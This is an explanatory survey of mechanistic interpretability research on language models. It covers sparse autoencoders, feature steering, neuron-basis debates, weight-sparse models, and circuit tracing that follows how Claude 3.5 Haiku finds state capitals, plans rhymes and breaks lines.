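In 2023 Anthropic showed that the method worked on a one-layer transformer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then the company's medium-sized production model. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) did the same for GPT-4 at OpenAI in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They replaced the penalty, which causes shrinkage, with a rule that keeps only the most active features, up to a fixed number, and sets the rest to zero.

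Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 autoencoders for the Gemma 2 models, whose weights are public. The autoencoders were trained with a penalty on the number of active features instead of their total strength, and they covered every layer of the two smaller models. The project used more than 20% of the computation needed to train GPT-3. Gemma 2 was well short of the frontier, but outside researchers could use the results.

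| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the model covered | One layer, halfway through | One layer, five-sixths of the way through | Every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter models, a few layers of the 27-billion one |
| Features in each dictionary | 1 million, 4 million and 34 million | 16 million | 16,000 to 1 million, over 30 million in total |
| Features that never became active in 10 million tokens | 2%, 35% and 65% | 7% | Not given |

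(Google has since released Gemma Scope 2, which, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026), covers the whole Gemma 3 family with both autoencoders and transcoders.)

Many of the features in Sonnet were highly specific. One was most active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English, Chinese, Russian and other languages, and on pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Another responded to errors in code, including division by zero and a misspelled variable name in three programming languages, but not to a typo in an English sentence. Few of the features corresponded to a single neuron. In a random sample of features from the smallest dictionary, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers.

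The labels can be inaccurate. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues that when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is active, the text usually has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues found that the feature's strong activations fitted the label, but weaker ones often occurred on text about other landmarks and tourist attractions. Labels can also be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the explanation "stop" scores highly on a common automated test. They also found that GPT-4 predicted text much less well when they replaced its activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions.

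The dictionaries were also far from complete. Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the largest dictionary had features for only about 60% of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended mostly on how often it appeared in the training text. The researchers estimated that a dictionary would need about a billion working features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. They thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding every feature, even in the one layer they studied.

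Larger dictionaries also split concepts that smaller ones had represented with a single feature. One San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary became two in the next and eleven in the largest. So the number of features in a dictionary isn't a count of the concepts in the model.

### What steering showed

Researchers can test whether a feature affects the model's output by steering, which means fixing the feature at an artificially high or low value during the forward pass. When the Golden Gate Bridge feature was fixed at ten times its usual maximum, Sonnet began describing itself as the bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to a version steered with this feature, *Golden Gate Claude*, for 24 hours. Turning up a code error feature made Sonnet produce a false error message for a correct program, and when the feature was turned far down, Sonnet gave the output that a buggy program would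 have produced without the bug.

The feature most relevant to algorithms responded to functions that add. It was active on a function defined as `x + y` and on a second function that called the first, but not on one defined as `x * y`. The researchers then gave Sonnet a function that multiplies, asked for its result on 1 and 2, and set the feature to five times its maximum activation. Sonnet's output was 3 instead of 2, with an explanation that the function returns the sum.

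This is good evidence that the feature helps to represent *which* operation the code performs. It tells us nothing about *how* Sonnet adds, since any correct method would give 3. Five times the maximum is also far outside anything the model meets in normal use, so the response may not reflect an ordinary run. (The researchers did have some evidence from ordinary runs. When Sonnet had to work out the result of code containing an addition function, this feature was among the ten with the largest estimated effect on the answer.)

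Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested steering more systematically, with mixed results, using 29 features related to social bias and politics. Moderate steering did little damage to Sonnet's general abilities, but stronger steering did a lot. Many features had the expected effect, but some also had unexpected ones. Turning up a feature for discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views increased the choice of anti-immigration answers by 22%, while a feature about immigration itself increased it by only 4%. The texts that activate a feature therefore don't reliably show how it affects the output.

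### From features to circuits

Templeton and colleagues also looked for intermediate steps in Sonnet's reasoning. They gave it the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", whose answer is Sacramento. Then they set each active feature to zero in turn and measured how far the score of "Sacramento" fell relative to "Albany". The five features with the largest effects were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. When the prompt was instead about the biggest rival of Bryant's team, the Bryant and Lakers features still mattered, but the California and Los Angeles features had little effect.

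These are the intermediate values you would expect if the model works out the team, then the state, then the capital. But all five features came from the same layer, so the experiment couldn't show that one led to another. The researchers called the example somewhat cherry-picked. For some other prompts, the same method found only features describing the input or the output.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had already started to build circuits from sparse autoencoder features instead of heads, layers or neurons. They looked for the features that causally affected a behaviour. For 36 + 59, a feature circuit might show that "the first number ends in 6" and "the second number ends in 9" both feed into "the answer ends in 5". That is much closer to a step in an algorithm than what an ordinary circuit might show, such as that a certain head affects a certain MLP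 layer.

Marks and colleagues used feature circuits to correct classifiers, in a method they called SHIFT. Suppose a classifier is meant to identify people's professions from short biographies but relies partly on their gender. A person can read through the features in its circuit and remove those that concern gender. In their experiments, removing features that a person judged irrelevant made a classifier generalise better. They also built an automated system that found thousands of feature circuits without anyone choosing the behaviours in advance. This work was on smaller models. Lieberum and colleagues released Gemma Scope a few months later, partly to let others extend such work to larger ones.

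### The gap at the end of 2024

Sorting the results by the kind of claim they support makes the gap easy to see. The strongest claims came from the smaller models.

| Kind of claim | Main results by the end of 2024 | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | Millions of features, many with sensible labels | Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 (sizes unpublished) |
| Localisation | Features that affect a particular answer; 45 heads and MLP layers that produce an answer letter | Claude 3 Sonnet; Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) |
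| Circuit | The last stage of choosing a letter; most of the circuit for the indirect object task | Chinchilla; Pythia (up to 2.8 billion) |
| Algorithm | Separate comparisons of a price with two limits; the steps of the indirect object task | Alpaca (7 billion); Pythia (up to 2.8 billion) |

Even these algorithm claims were partial, and nobody had an account of a frontier model that came close to the one for modular addition.

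The researchers acknowledged the limits of their work. Lieberum and colleagues, introducing Gemma Scope, called sparse autoencoders "still an immature technique", and Templeton and colleagues said they had no rigorous way to check whether their features faithfully captured the model's computations. In January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, by Sharkey and colleagues, catalogued what the field couldn't yet do. Its authors came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research, EleutherAI, MIT and many other institutions, and included at least one researcher from each of the studies in the table.

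## Why is the analysis harder on large models?

As a model gets larger, the number of possible interactions between its parts grows much faster than the number of parts. GPT-2 small has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which makes 9,504 pairs in which a head in one layer could influence a head in a later one. Chinchilla has 5,120 heads across 80 layers, which makes about 13 million such pairs. It has about 36 times as many heads as GPT-2 small but nearly 1,400 times as many pairs. These counts leave out the MLP neurons.

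Software can find the connections that matter, but a person still has to work out what they do. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) spent roughly a researcher-day on each of three circuits. These circuits were unusually easy to interpret, because the tasks were very simple, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark, and OpenAI had trained the models specifically to be interpretable. Even at that rate, one person working 250 days a year would need 40 years to analyse 10,000 behaviours.

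Many behaviours are also the sum of many small contributions. The 45 heads and MLP layers that produce Chinchilla's answer letter together account for 80% of the positive effect, an average of less than 2% each. Removing any one of them may change little, especially if other parts compensate. Single weights have even smaller effects. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) reports the effects of removing weights one at a time from four small models. In the two ordinary models, hardly any weight changed the loss by as much as 0.0001, and effects below a millionth were indistinguishable from measurement noise.

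An explanation may hold only for the prompts used to find it, because one component can take part in many circuits and do something different in each. For example, an explanation of how Chinchilla picks the letter of a multiple-choice answer held only partly when researchers changed the answer labels. A larger model has more behaviours, so a narrow explanation can fail in more cases.

Closed weights are a serious obstacle, but only for researchers outside the company. When Gao and colleagues published their 2024 study of GPT-4, OpenAI released the autoencoders for GPT-2 small but only a public viewer for GPT-4, showing the texts that activate a feature. Outsiders therefore couldn't switch off a feature in GPT-4 and see what changed.

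### What an autoencoder loses

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they couldn't interpret the neurons, but an autoencoder never reproduces the model's activations exactly. To measure how much is missing, researchers run the model up to a certain layer, replace the activation vector there with the autoencoder's version, and let the forward pass continue. The loss rises, and many papers have reported the rise as "loss recovered":

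$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{autoencoder}} - L_{\text{model}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss when the researchers set the whole vector to zero. OpenAI's largest autoencoder for GPT-4 scored 98.2% by this measure, but setting the whole residual stream to zero wrecks the model's predictions, so almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison.

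Gao and colleagues preferred to estimate how much computation it would take to train a model from scratch to the same loss. For GPT-4 with the autoencoder in place, this was 10% of the computation OpenAI used to pretrain GPT-4.

Both figures can be true because the last small improvements in loss are extremely expensive. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.2 with the autoencoder and to 12.0 with the vector set to zero. Loss recovered is 1 − 0.2/10, or 98%. Now suppose that a similar model, trained with a tenth of the computation, also has a loss of 2.2. Then the missing 2% is worth nine-tenths of the training. (These numbers are invented, but they give about the same two results as GPT-4.)

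Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, argued that many people outside the field didn't realise how large this loss was. Extrapolating from published scaling curves, he estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders at a single layer usually degrades a model to the level of one trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. A circuit made of features needs autoencoders at several layers, and their errors may add up. Leo Gao, who led the GPT-4 study, basically agreed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also thought the point was right, but noted that the correct scaling curve is usually hard to find and guessed that autoencoders could be useful anyway.

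The part of a model's activity that an autoencoder misses might contain some of an algorithm's steps. A larger dictionary reduces this error, but in the GPT-4 family, larger models needed larger autoencoders to reach the same error, and their error shrank more slowly as the dictionary grew. The researchers' formula for the error also fitted much better when it included a minimum that no dictionary size would remove. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) suggested that a full map of a frontier model's concepts might take billions or trillions of features. Anthropic's researchers thought that finding all the features in all the layers would take much more computation than training the model had, according to a passage quoted in *Quick thoughts on scaling monosemanticity*.

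### Google DeepMind's negative results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether autoencoders, though imperfect, could help with the practical task of detecting harmful requests. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported on classifiers that do this using the activations of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They trained the classifiers on one collection of prompts and tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources. Some of the harmful requests came with jailbreaks (texts meant to get around a model's safety training) that the classifiers hadn't been trained on. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters.

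An ordinary linear probe, which uses the whole activation vector, scored 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Classifiers that used a single autoencoder feature did much worse and couldn't fit the training prompts. Classifiers that used about 20 features fit the training prompts and did well on new prompts of the same kind, but they did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar ones. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half of the gap. The researchers had expected autoencoder features to do well on the unfamiliar prompts, because a classifier that can use only a few meaningful features should have less opportunity to pick up accidental patterns.

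Part of the problem was reconstruction error. When the team trained the linear probe on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations instead of the originals, its score fell by about 0.002 on familiar prompts and by 0.048 on unfamiliar ones. The autoencoder had discarded information that the probe needed mainly for unfamiliar prompts.

The features did help the team find a flaw in the data. A feature that responded to question marks was among the best at separating the two classes, because only the harmless prompts included questions. The team fixed this before the comparison, which may have kept the linear probe from learning the same shortcut. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could also match autoencoders at spotting such flaws.

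Smith and colleagues made basic research on autoencoders a lower priority and speculated that the field had over-invested in them, though they didn't consider autoencoders useless. Their results are less informative about whether autoencoders can reveal algorithms. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case even a perfect dictionary would have no feature for it, or it may have one that the autoencoder missed. The team guessed that several such explanations were partly true.

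### Was superposition the obstacle?

Researchers could avoid reconstruction error altogether if they could interpret the neurons themselves. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features, and traced circuits directly from neuron to neuron.

In October, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that superposition had been the wrong diagnosis from the start. Cammarata had helped make that diagnosis as a co-author of *Zoom In*. He now works at Goodfire, which sells interpretability products and so has a commercial interest in the answer. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly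 interested in Cammarata's work.

Some of Cammarata's evidence comes from image models. *Zoom In* described a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons, as if stored there for later use. He now reports that no later part of the network uses that combination. He also retrained the same kind of network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural components. In the new version's last layer, 99% to 100% of the neurons were interpretable, compared with almost none in the original's. Neurons in smaller versions covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. They didn't combine unrelated things, which the superposition hypothesis predicts they would.

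Cammarata's main figure for language models comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activity separately, calling each a "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, another 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% aren't yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that he had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

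The 90% depends on two choices that Cammarata discusses at length:

- **How weak an activation counts.** One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic, but its weaker activations include other voyages and steam engines. In small samples restricted to strong activations, the share of poles that aren't arbitrary mixtures rises to about 97%.
- **What counts as one job.** Another neuron at first picked out the letters "iy". Later in training it also responded to "diy", and eventually to the full phrase "do it yourself", where those two letters never stand side by side. Cammarata treats this as a single job that has branched out. A stricter judge could count two or three.

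He calls the essay a working hypothesis and advises readers not to rely too much on the number. The number is also a share of poles, which may differ from the share of the computation. Smith and colleagues had warned of this problem with autoencoders, where a good average can hide a few uninterpretable features that are active very often.

The argument combines two claims that are easy to confuse, one about polysemantic neurons and one about superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron can respond to unrelated things without any superposition. Suppose a model stores two features in two neurons, along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are at right angles and there are no more features than neurons. Polysemantic neurons therefore don't prove superposition. Similarly, even if most neurons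 respond mainly to one feature, the model may still store other features across combinations of neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) found both arrangements in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, with features in superposition in the early layers and seemingly dedicated neurons in the middle ones.

### Testing what neurons do

Goodfire published more systematic evidence in November in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). The paper studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each MLP layer in such a model contains many separate groups of neurons, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

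The researchers first set the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations to zero on every forward pass, which raised the loss by 2.9%. That increase is small, but in the invented example above, where cutting training computation tenfold raises the loss by 0.2, a 2.9% rise from 2.0 is equivalent to losing nearly half of the computation.

Next, they traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped the results into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode, or one far more important than the rest. But they acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes.

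Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron, and the researchers tested how well another model could use it:

| Test of the description | Result |
|---|---|
| Tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text | 95% accuracy |
| Predict the neuron's activity token by token, and put the predictions in place of the real activity | Repairs 73% of the repairable damage from ablating the neuron |
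| Write text that activates the neuron | Stronger activation than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text |

The first test is fairly easy because a description as loose as "American states" would usually distinguish passages about Colorado from random text. The second is much more demanding, but the 73% applies only to strong activations. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons have most of their influence above the 97th percentile of their activity or below the 3rd, and that their descriptions are weaker between those limits.

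Later that month, two researchers at Anthropic tested the usual objections to studying neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) defined what a neuron does by what it adds to the model's output as well as by what activates it. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" for both a question about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and one about the author of a Gospel (the apostle John). The neuron seems polysemantic if you look only at the texts that activate it, and an automated description of those texts doesn't mention the name.

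They tested three objections:

- **A neuron responds to unrelated inputs.** It added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.
- **The meaning of a representation changes from layer to layer.** When they moved a neuron's output to other layers, it kept roughly the same meaning across most of them.
- **Facts are spread over many neurons.** This one held up. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but the neurons involved generally represented related concepts.

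The 1% and Goodfire's 90% measure different things. A neuron could add one concept on one prompt and an unrelated concept on another without ever adding two at once.

Shone and Dunlap (2026) also tried neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Autoencoder features had also done worse than such classifiers in Google DeepMind's study. But neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

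### Objections to the neuron results

Goodfire's sparsity figure came from a single model. The main quantitative reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* by the pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026), tested 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It kept only the strongest neurons on each token and counted how many each model needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, although these made up a smaller share of their total.

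| Model family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% while the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number of neurons in that share rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. A researcher trying to follow a computation has to deal with all of them and with how they interact. The number of possible pairs rises from about 100 million to about 40 billion. Most pairs presumably don't interact in any important way, but the researcher has to find the ones that do.

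inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's 7.8% leaves out the shared expert, a group of neurons that processes every token. With that group included, Goodfire's rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, although 12% would be enough if one ranked them all together. The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are, because it has already sorted the tokens they receive. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with an ordinary clustering method had almost the same effect. The study hasn't repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the router depends much less on which token it is sorting. None of this tests whether the descriptions are right, and a study of the 90% figure is still to come.

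A different objection is that the results depend on the text used to get them. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises the work but wants to see it repeated on gibberish, jailbreaks, and patterns that a model can only learn from the prompt. People want to understand models partly to predict unexpected behaviour, so explanations matter most on unusual inputs. testingthewaters adds that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether the results carry over to models with secret architectures, but thinks at least some of the work will probably transfer.

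Even a perfect description of every neuron wouldn't amount to an algorithm. Researchers could know when the neuron for sums like 6 + 9 is active and still not know whether later layers use it for the carry or only for the last digit. OpenAI made the same point about features in 2024, when it called finding them only one step and said that work remained on how the model computes and uses them. Tigges and colleagues have started on this by tracing each neuron's connections. But knowing each neuron's role separately still doesn't fully explain how thousands of them produce an answer together.

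### Training models to be easier to interpret

Another way to make the analysis easier is to train a model to have fewer connections. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small transformers trained on Python code. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They gradually kept fewer weights, until only about 1 in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few places in the residual stream, which limits how widely the model can spread a concept.

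The models were tested on 20 tasks with two possible answers each. For each task, an automated method searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when the rest of the model was fixed at its average activity. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss on its training data. Removing only a task's circuit severely damaged performance on that task.

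The circuit for closing a string has only nine connections, and every step of its algorithm is visible in the weights. One neuron in the first MLP layer is active at any opening quotation mark. A second neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal raises the score of the matching mark.

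Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head tests whether the average is high enough to indicate a list inside a list. But the average falls as the number of tokens grows. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40, which is less than the 0.1 from a single bracket among 10. So the researchers predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed too, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that they use a similar method.

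Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models ever to reach the frontier, because they are extremely inefficient to train and run. Making a model sparser also makes it less capable. This trade-off was better in larger models, but the team hadn't managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

Researchers hope to use sparse models to explain ordinary ones. In preliminary experiments, they trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one. Before every attention and MLP layer, "bridges" translate activations between the two models, so a forward pass can start in one and finish in the other. Training pushes the predictions of these mixed passes towards the dense model's. A circuit in the sparse model might then explain a behaviour of the dense one. But each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so this method also suffers from reconstruction error.

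### Letting AI do the analysis

AI agents can do much of the work that used to limit researchers, as they did in describing neurons for Goodfire. Checking their explanations without a person reading each one is harder. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim built an automated check for explanations of single MLP weights.

For each weight, their software sets it to zero and finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, reads these passages and writes 100 short Python functions, each a guess about when the weight matters. One might return "true" after a verb of speaking, such as "shouted". The software then tests every guess in two ways:

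- **Recovery.** It restores the weight only where the guess applies. If removing the weight everywhere had raised the loss by 0.0010, and the rise is now only 0.0002, recovery is 80%.
- **Inverse.** It restores the weight only where the guess doesn't apply. If the rise is still 0.0009, this recovers just 10%.

The score is the lower of recovery and 100% minus the inverse. Here it is 80%, and a guess needs 75% to pass. A guess also can't apply to more than half of the text, because otherwise the guess "always" would pass.

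| Model | Pass on the text used to write the guess | Pass on new text | Pass reliably over ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The first and last columns show that automated explanations can seem correct on the original text and still fail a stricter test. In Pythia-70m, a model thousands of times smaller than the frontier models of its day, 12% of the sampled weights seemed to have an explanation when checked only on the original text, but nearly all of those explanations failed the strictest test. A much larger share passed in the sparse models.

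A function that passes the test identifies *when* a weight matters, but the researchers leave open what the weight contributes to the computation. They hope to apply the method to frontier models eventually, but someone would first have to find a way to divide a dense model into parts that are as easy to explain as a sparse model's weights.

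## What has been traced inside production models since 2025?

In March 2025 Anthropic published circuit tracing, a method for following how one feature leads to another inside a model, and applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a single prompt, the method produces an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced other features and the output.

### How circuit tracing works

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) first train a transcoder, a second network that imitates the model's MLP layers using sparse features. The transcoder receives the same input as an MLP layer and is trained to produce the same output, so its features can stand in for the layer's neurons. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, only reconstructs the activations at one point in the model.

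In a cross-layer transcoder, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If $a^k$ lists the activities of the features that read at layer $k$, the estimated output of MLP layer $l$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\,l} = \sum_{k=1}^{l} W^{k\to l}\,a^k$$

where the matrices $W$ are learned. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which an average of 235 were active at each token.

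Substituting these features for the MLP neurons gives a "replacement model". For a small 18-layer model, a replacement model with 10 million features matched the original's top prediction for the next token on 50% of the prompts tested. The test left out prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80% confident. The 50% figure doesn't apply to Haiku, whose transcoder had a reconstruction error of 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model's.

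The researchers therefore correct the replacement model for each prompt they study. They add error terms that make up the difference from the original model and freeze the attention patterns at their values from the original's forward pass. These corrections force the output to match the original's exactly, but the corrected model could still compute that output in a different way.

Freezing attention also makes the effects between features easy to calculate, because each feature's input becomes a simple sum. Feature $s$ contributes

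$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\,w_{s\to t}$$

to feature $t$, where $a_s$ is its activity and $w_{s\to t}$ is the combined weight of the direct paths between them. Suppose a "Texas" feature has an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature, and a "say a capital" feature has an activity of 3 and a weight of 0.6. They contribute 2.0 and 1.8, so "say Austin" receives 3.8.

The full graph can have millions of connections even for a short prompt. The researchers prune the least influential parts, which typically removes nine-tenths of the features and other nodes but loses about 20% of the behaviour that the graph explains. They then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

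The graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about the original. To test it, the researchers suppress or strengthen a group of features in the original model and check whether other features and the output change as the graph predicts. Across many pairs of features, the influence shown in the graph correlated at 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the earlier feature. Predictions were reasonably good a few layers after a change but much worse many layers later.

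These interventions are fairly coarse. The researchers usually changed several features at once, kept attention frozen, and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues, who applied the method to Haiku, note that some effects on other features are bound to agree with the graph because of how the intervention works. They rely most on changes in the model's output.

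"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" estimates that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published cases are the successes. According to Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen, several groups have since built their own versions of the method for open models, including Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B.

### From Dallas to Austin

Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues found evidence that it works out that the state is Texas and then recalls the capital, while also using a memorised link between Dallas and Austin. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which joined with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin".

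When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the "say a capital" features hardly changed, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "say a capital" features, Haiku completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. Haiku answered "Sacramento" when they replaced the Texas features with the California features from a matching prompt about Oakland.

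The 2024 experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet, which used a question about Kobe Bryant's team, found similar intermediate values, but all in one layer. The Haiku experiments show that one value leads to the next, which supports the claim that the model uses a short algorithm to find the state and then its capital. The claim covers a narrow range of prompts. Swapping in places that weren't US states sometimes took a much stronger intervention, so the second step doesn't work equally well for every place.

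The shortcut is less certain, because a cross-layer transcoder can make a multi-step process look shorter than it is. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Ameisen and colleagues found a chain of seven Copenhagen features when they used a separate transcoder for each layer. The cross-layer version reduced them to features in the first layer. That makes the graph easier to read, but the original model may have a chain. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model with a known circuit. The transcoder rewrote a multi-step circuit as a sum of one-step circuits, and common penalties on active features favored this. Preliminary evidence suggests similar discrepancies in real language models.

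### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph showed that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line. The researchers had initially expected Haiku to reach the end of a line before choosing a word that rhymed and made sense.

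To test whether these features affect the last word, the researchers suppressed them and strengthened a feature for "green" instead. The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green", and Haiku ended the line with the injected word 70% of the time. It usually wrote a sensible line leading up to that word, such as one about a meadow for "green".

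The planned word also affects the words before it. The "rabbit" features helped produce "like", and suppressing them changed the wording to suit "habit".

These experiments support the claim that Haiku sometimes stores a future word and writes towards it. They don't show how often it plans. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have had no feature for the word it planned.

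### What frozen attention leaves out

An attribution graph shows what information an attention head moved, but not why the head attended to the place it took the information from. For example, given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows only that the earlier "Sally" led to the predicted one. It doesn't show the model matching the second "Aunt" with the first, which is the essential step in the induction circuit that researchers had already understood in tiny models.

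In July 2025 Anthropic published a way to add this information, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. When researchers write the activations at the current position and an earlier one as sums of features, the score for the match between a head's query and key vectors becomes a sum over pairs of features:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{m,n} a_m\,b_n\,(W_Q d_m)\cdot(W_K d_n)$$

Here $a_m$ and $b_n$ are the activities of features at the current and earlier positions, $d_m$ and $d_n$ are their directions, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce the head's queries and keys. A large positive term means this pair of features draws the head's attention to the earlier position.

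With 235 active features at each position, one attention head has about 55,000 feature pairs for every two positions it compares. Several heads may also produce the behaviour together, in which case no single head's pairs explain it.

### Counting the characters in a line

Analysing these pairs helped Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) produce one of the most complete accounts of an algorithm in a production model. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* examines how Haiku breaks lines in text with a fixed line width. The model receives only tokens, which aren't labelled with their lengths, so it can't see how much room is left on a line as a person can.

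The algorithm has four steps:

1. Add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break.
2. Measure the earlier lines in a similar way to get the line width.
3. Compare the two to get the number of characters remaining.
4. Start a new line if the next word is too long to fit.

In the researchers' main example, the line width was 50 characters and the current line had 42, leaving 8. The rest of the sentence was " aluminum.", which takes 10 characters including the space and full stop, so Haiku started a new line.

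**How Haiku represents the count.** The researchers averaged Haiku's activations for each character count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variance. Ten features covered the curve in overlapping stretches, such as one for roughly 35 to 55 characters and another for 45 to 65. A linear probe explained 98.5% of the variance in the count, so anyone who relied on it might have concluded that the model stores the count along a straight line.

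**How it compares the count with the width.** On a curve, the model can compare two numbers by rotating one of them. As a simplified example, place a count of $i$ characters on a circle at an angle of $2i$ degrees, and a line width of $k$ at $2k$ degrees. If an attention head turns the count forward by 10 degrees, its match with the width is

$$\cos\big(2(k-i-5)^\circ\big)$$

This is greatest when exactly five characters remain, whatever the line width. Haiku has heads that do something similar with more complicated curves. The query carries the current count, and the key at the previous line break carries the width. The head attends to that line break when the count is slightly smaller than the width. One head gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, but several heads with different offsets together distinguish them.

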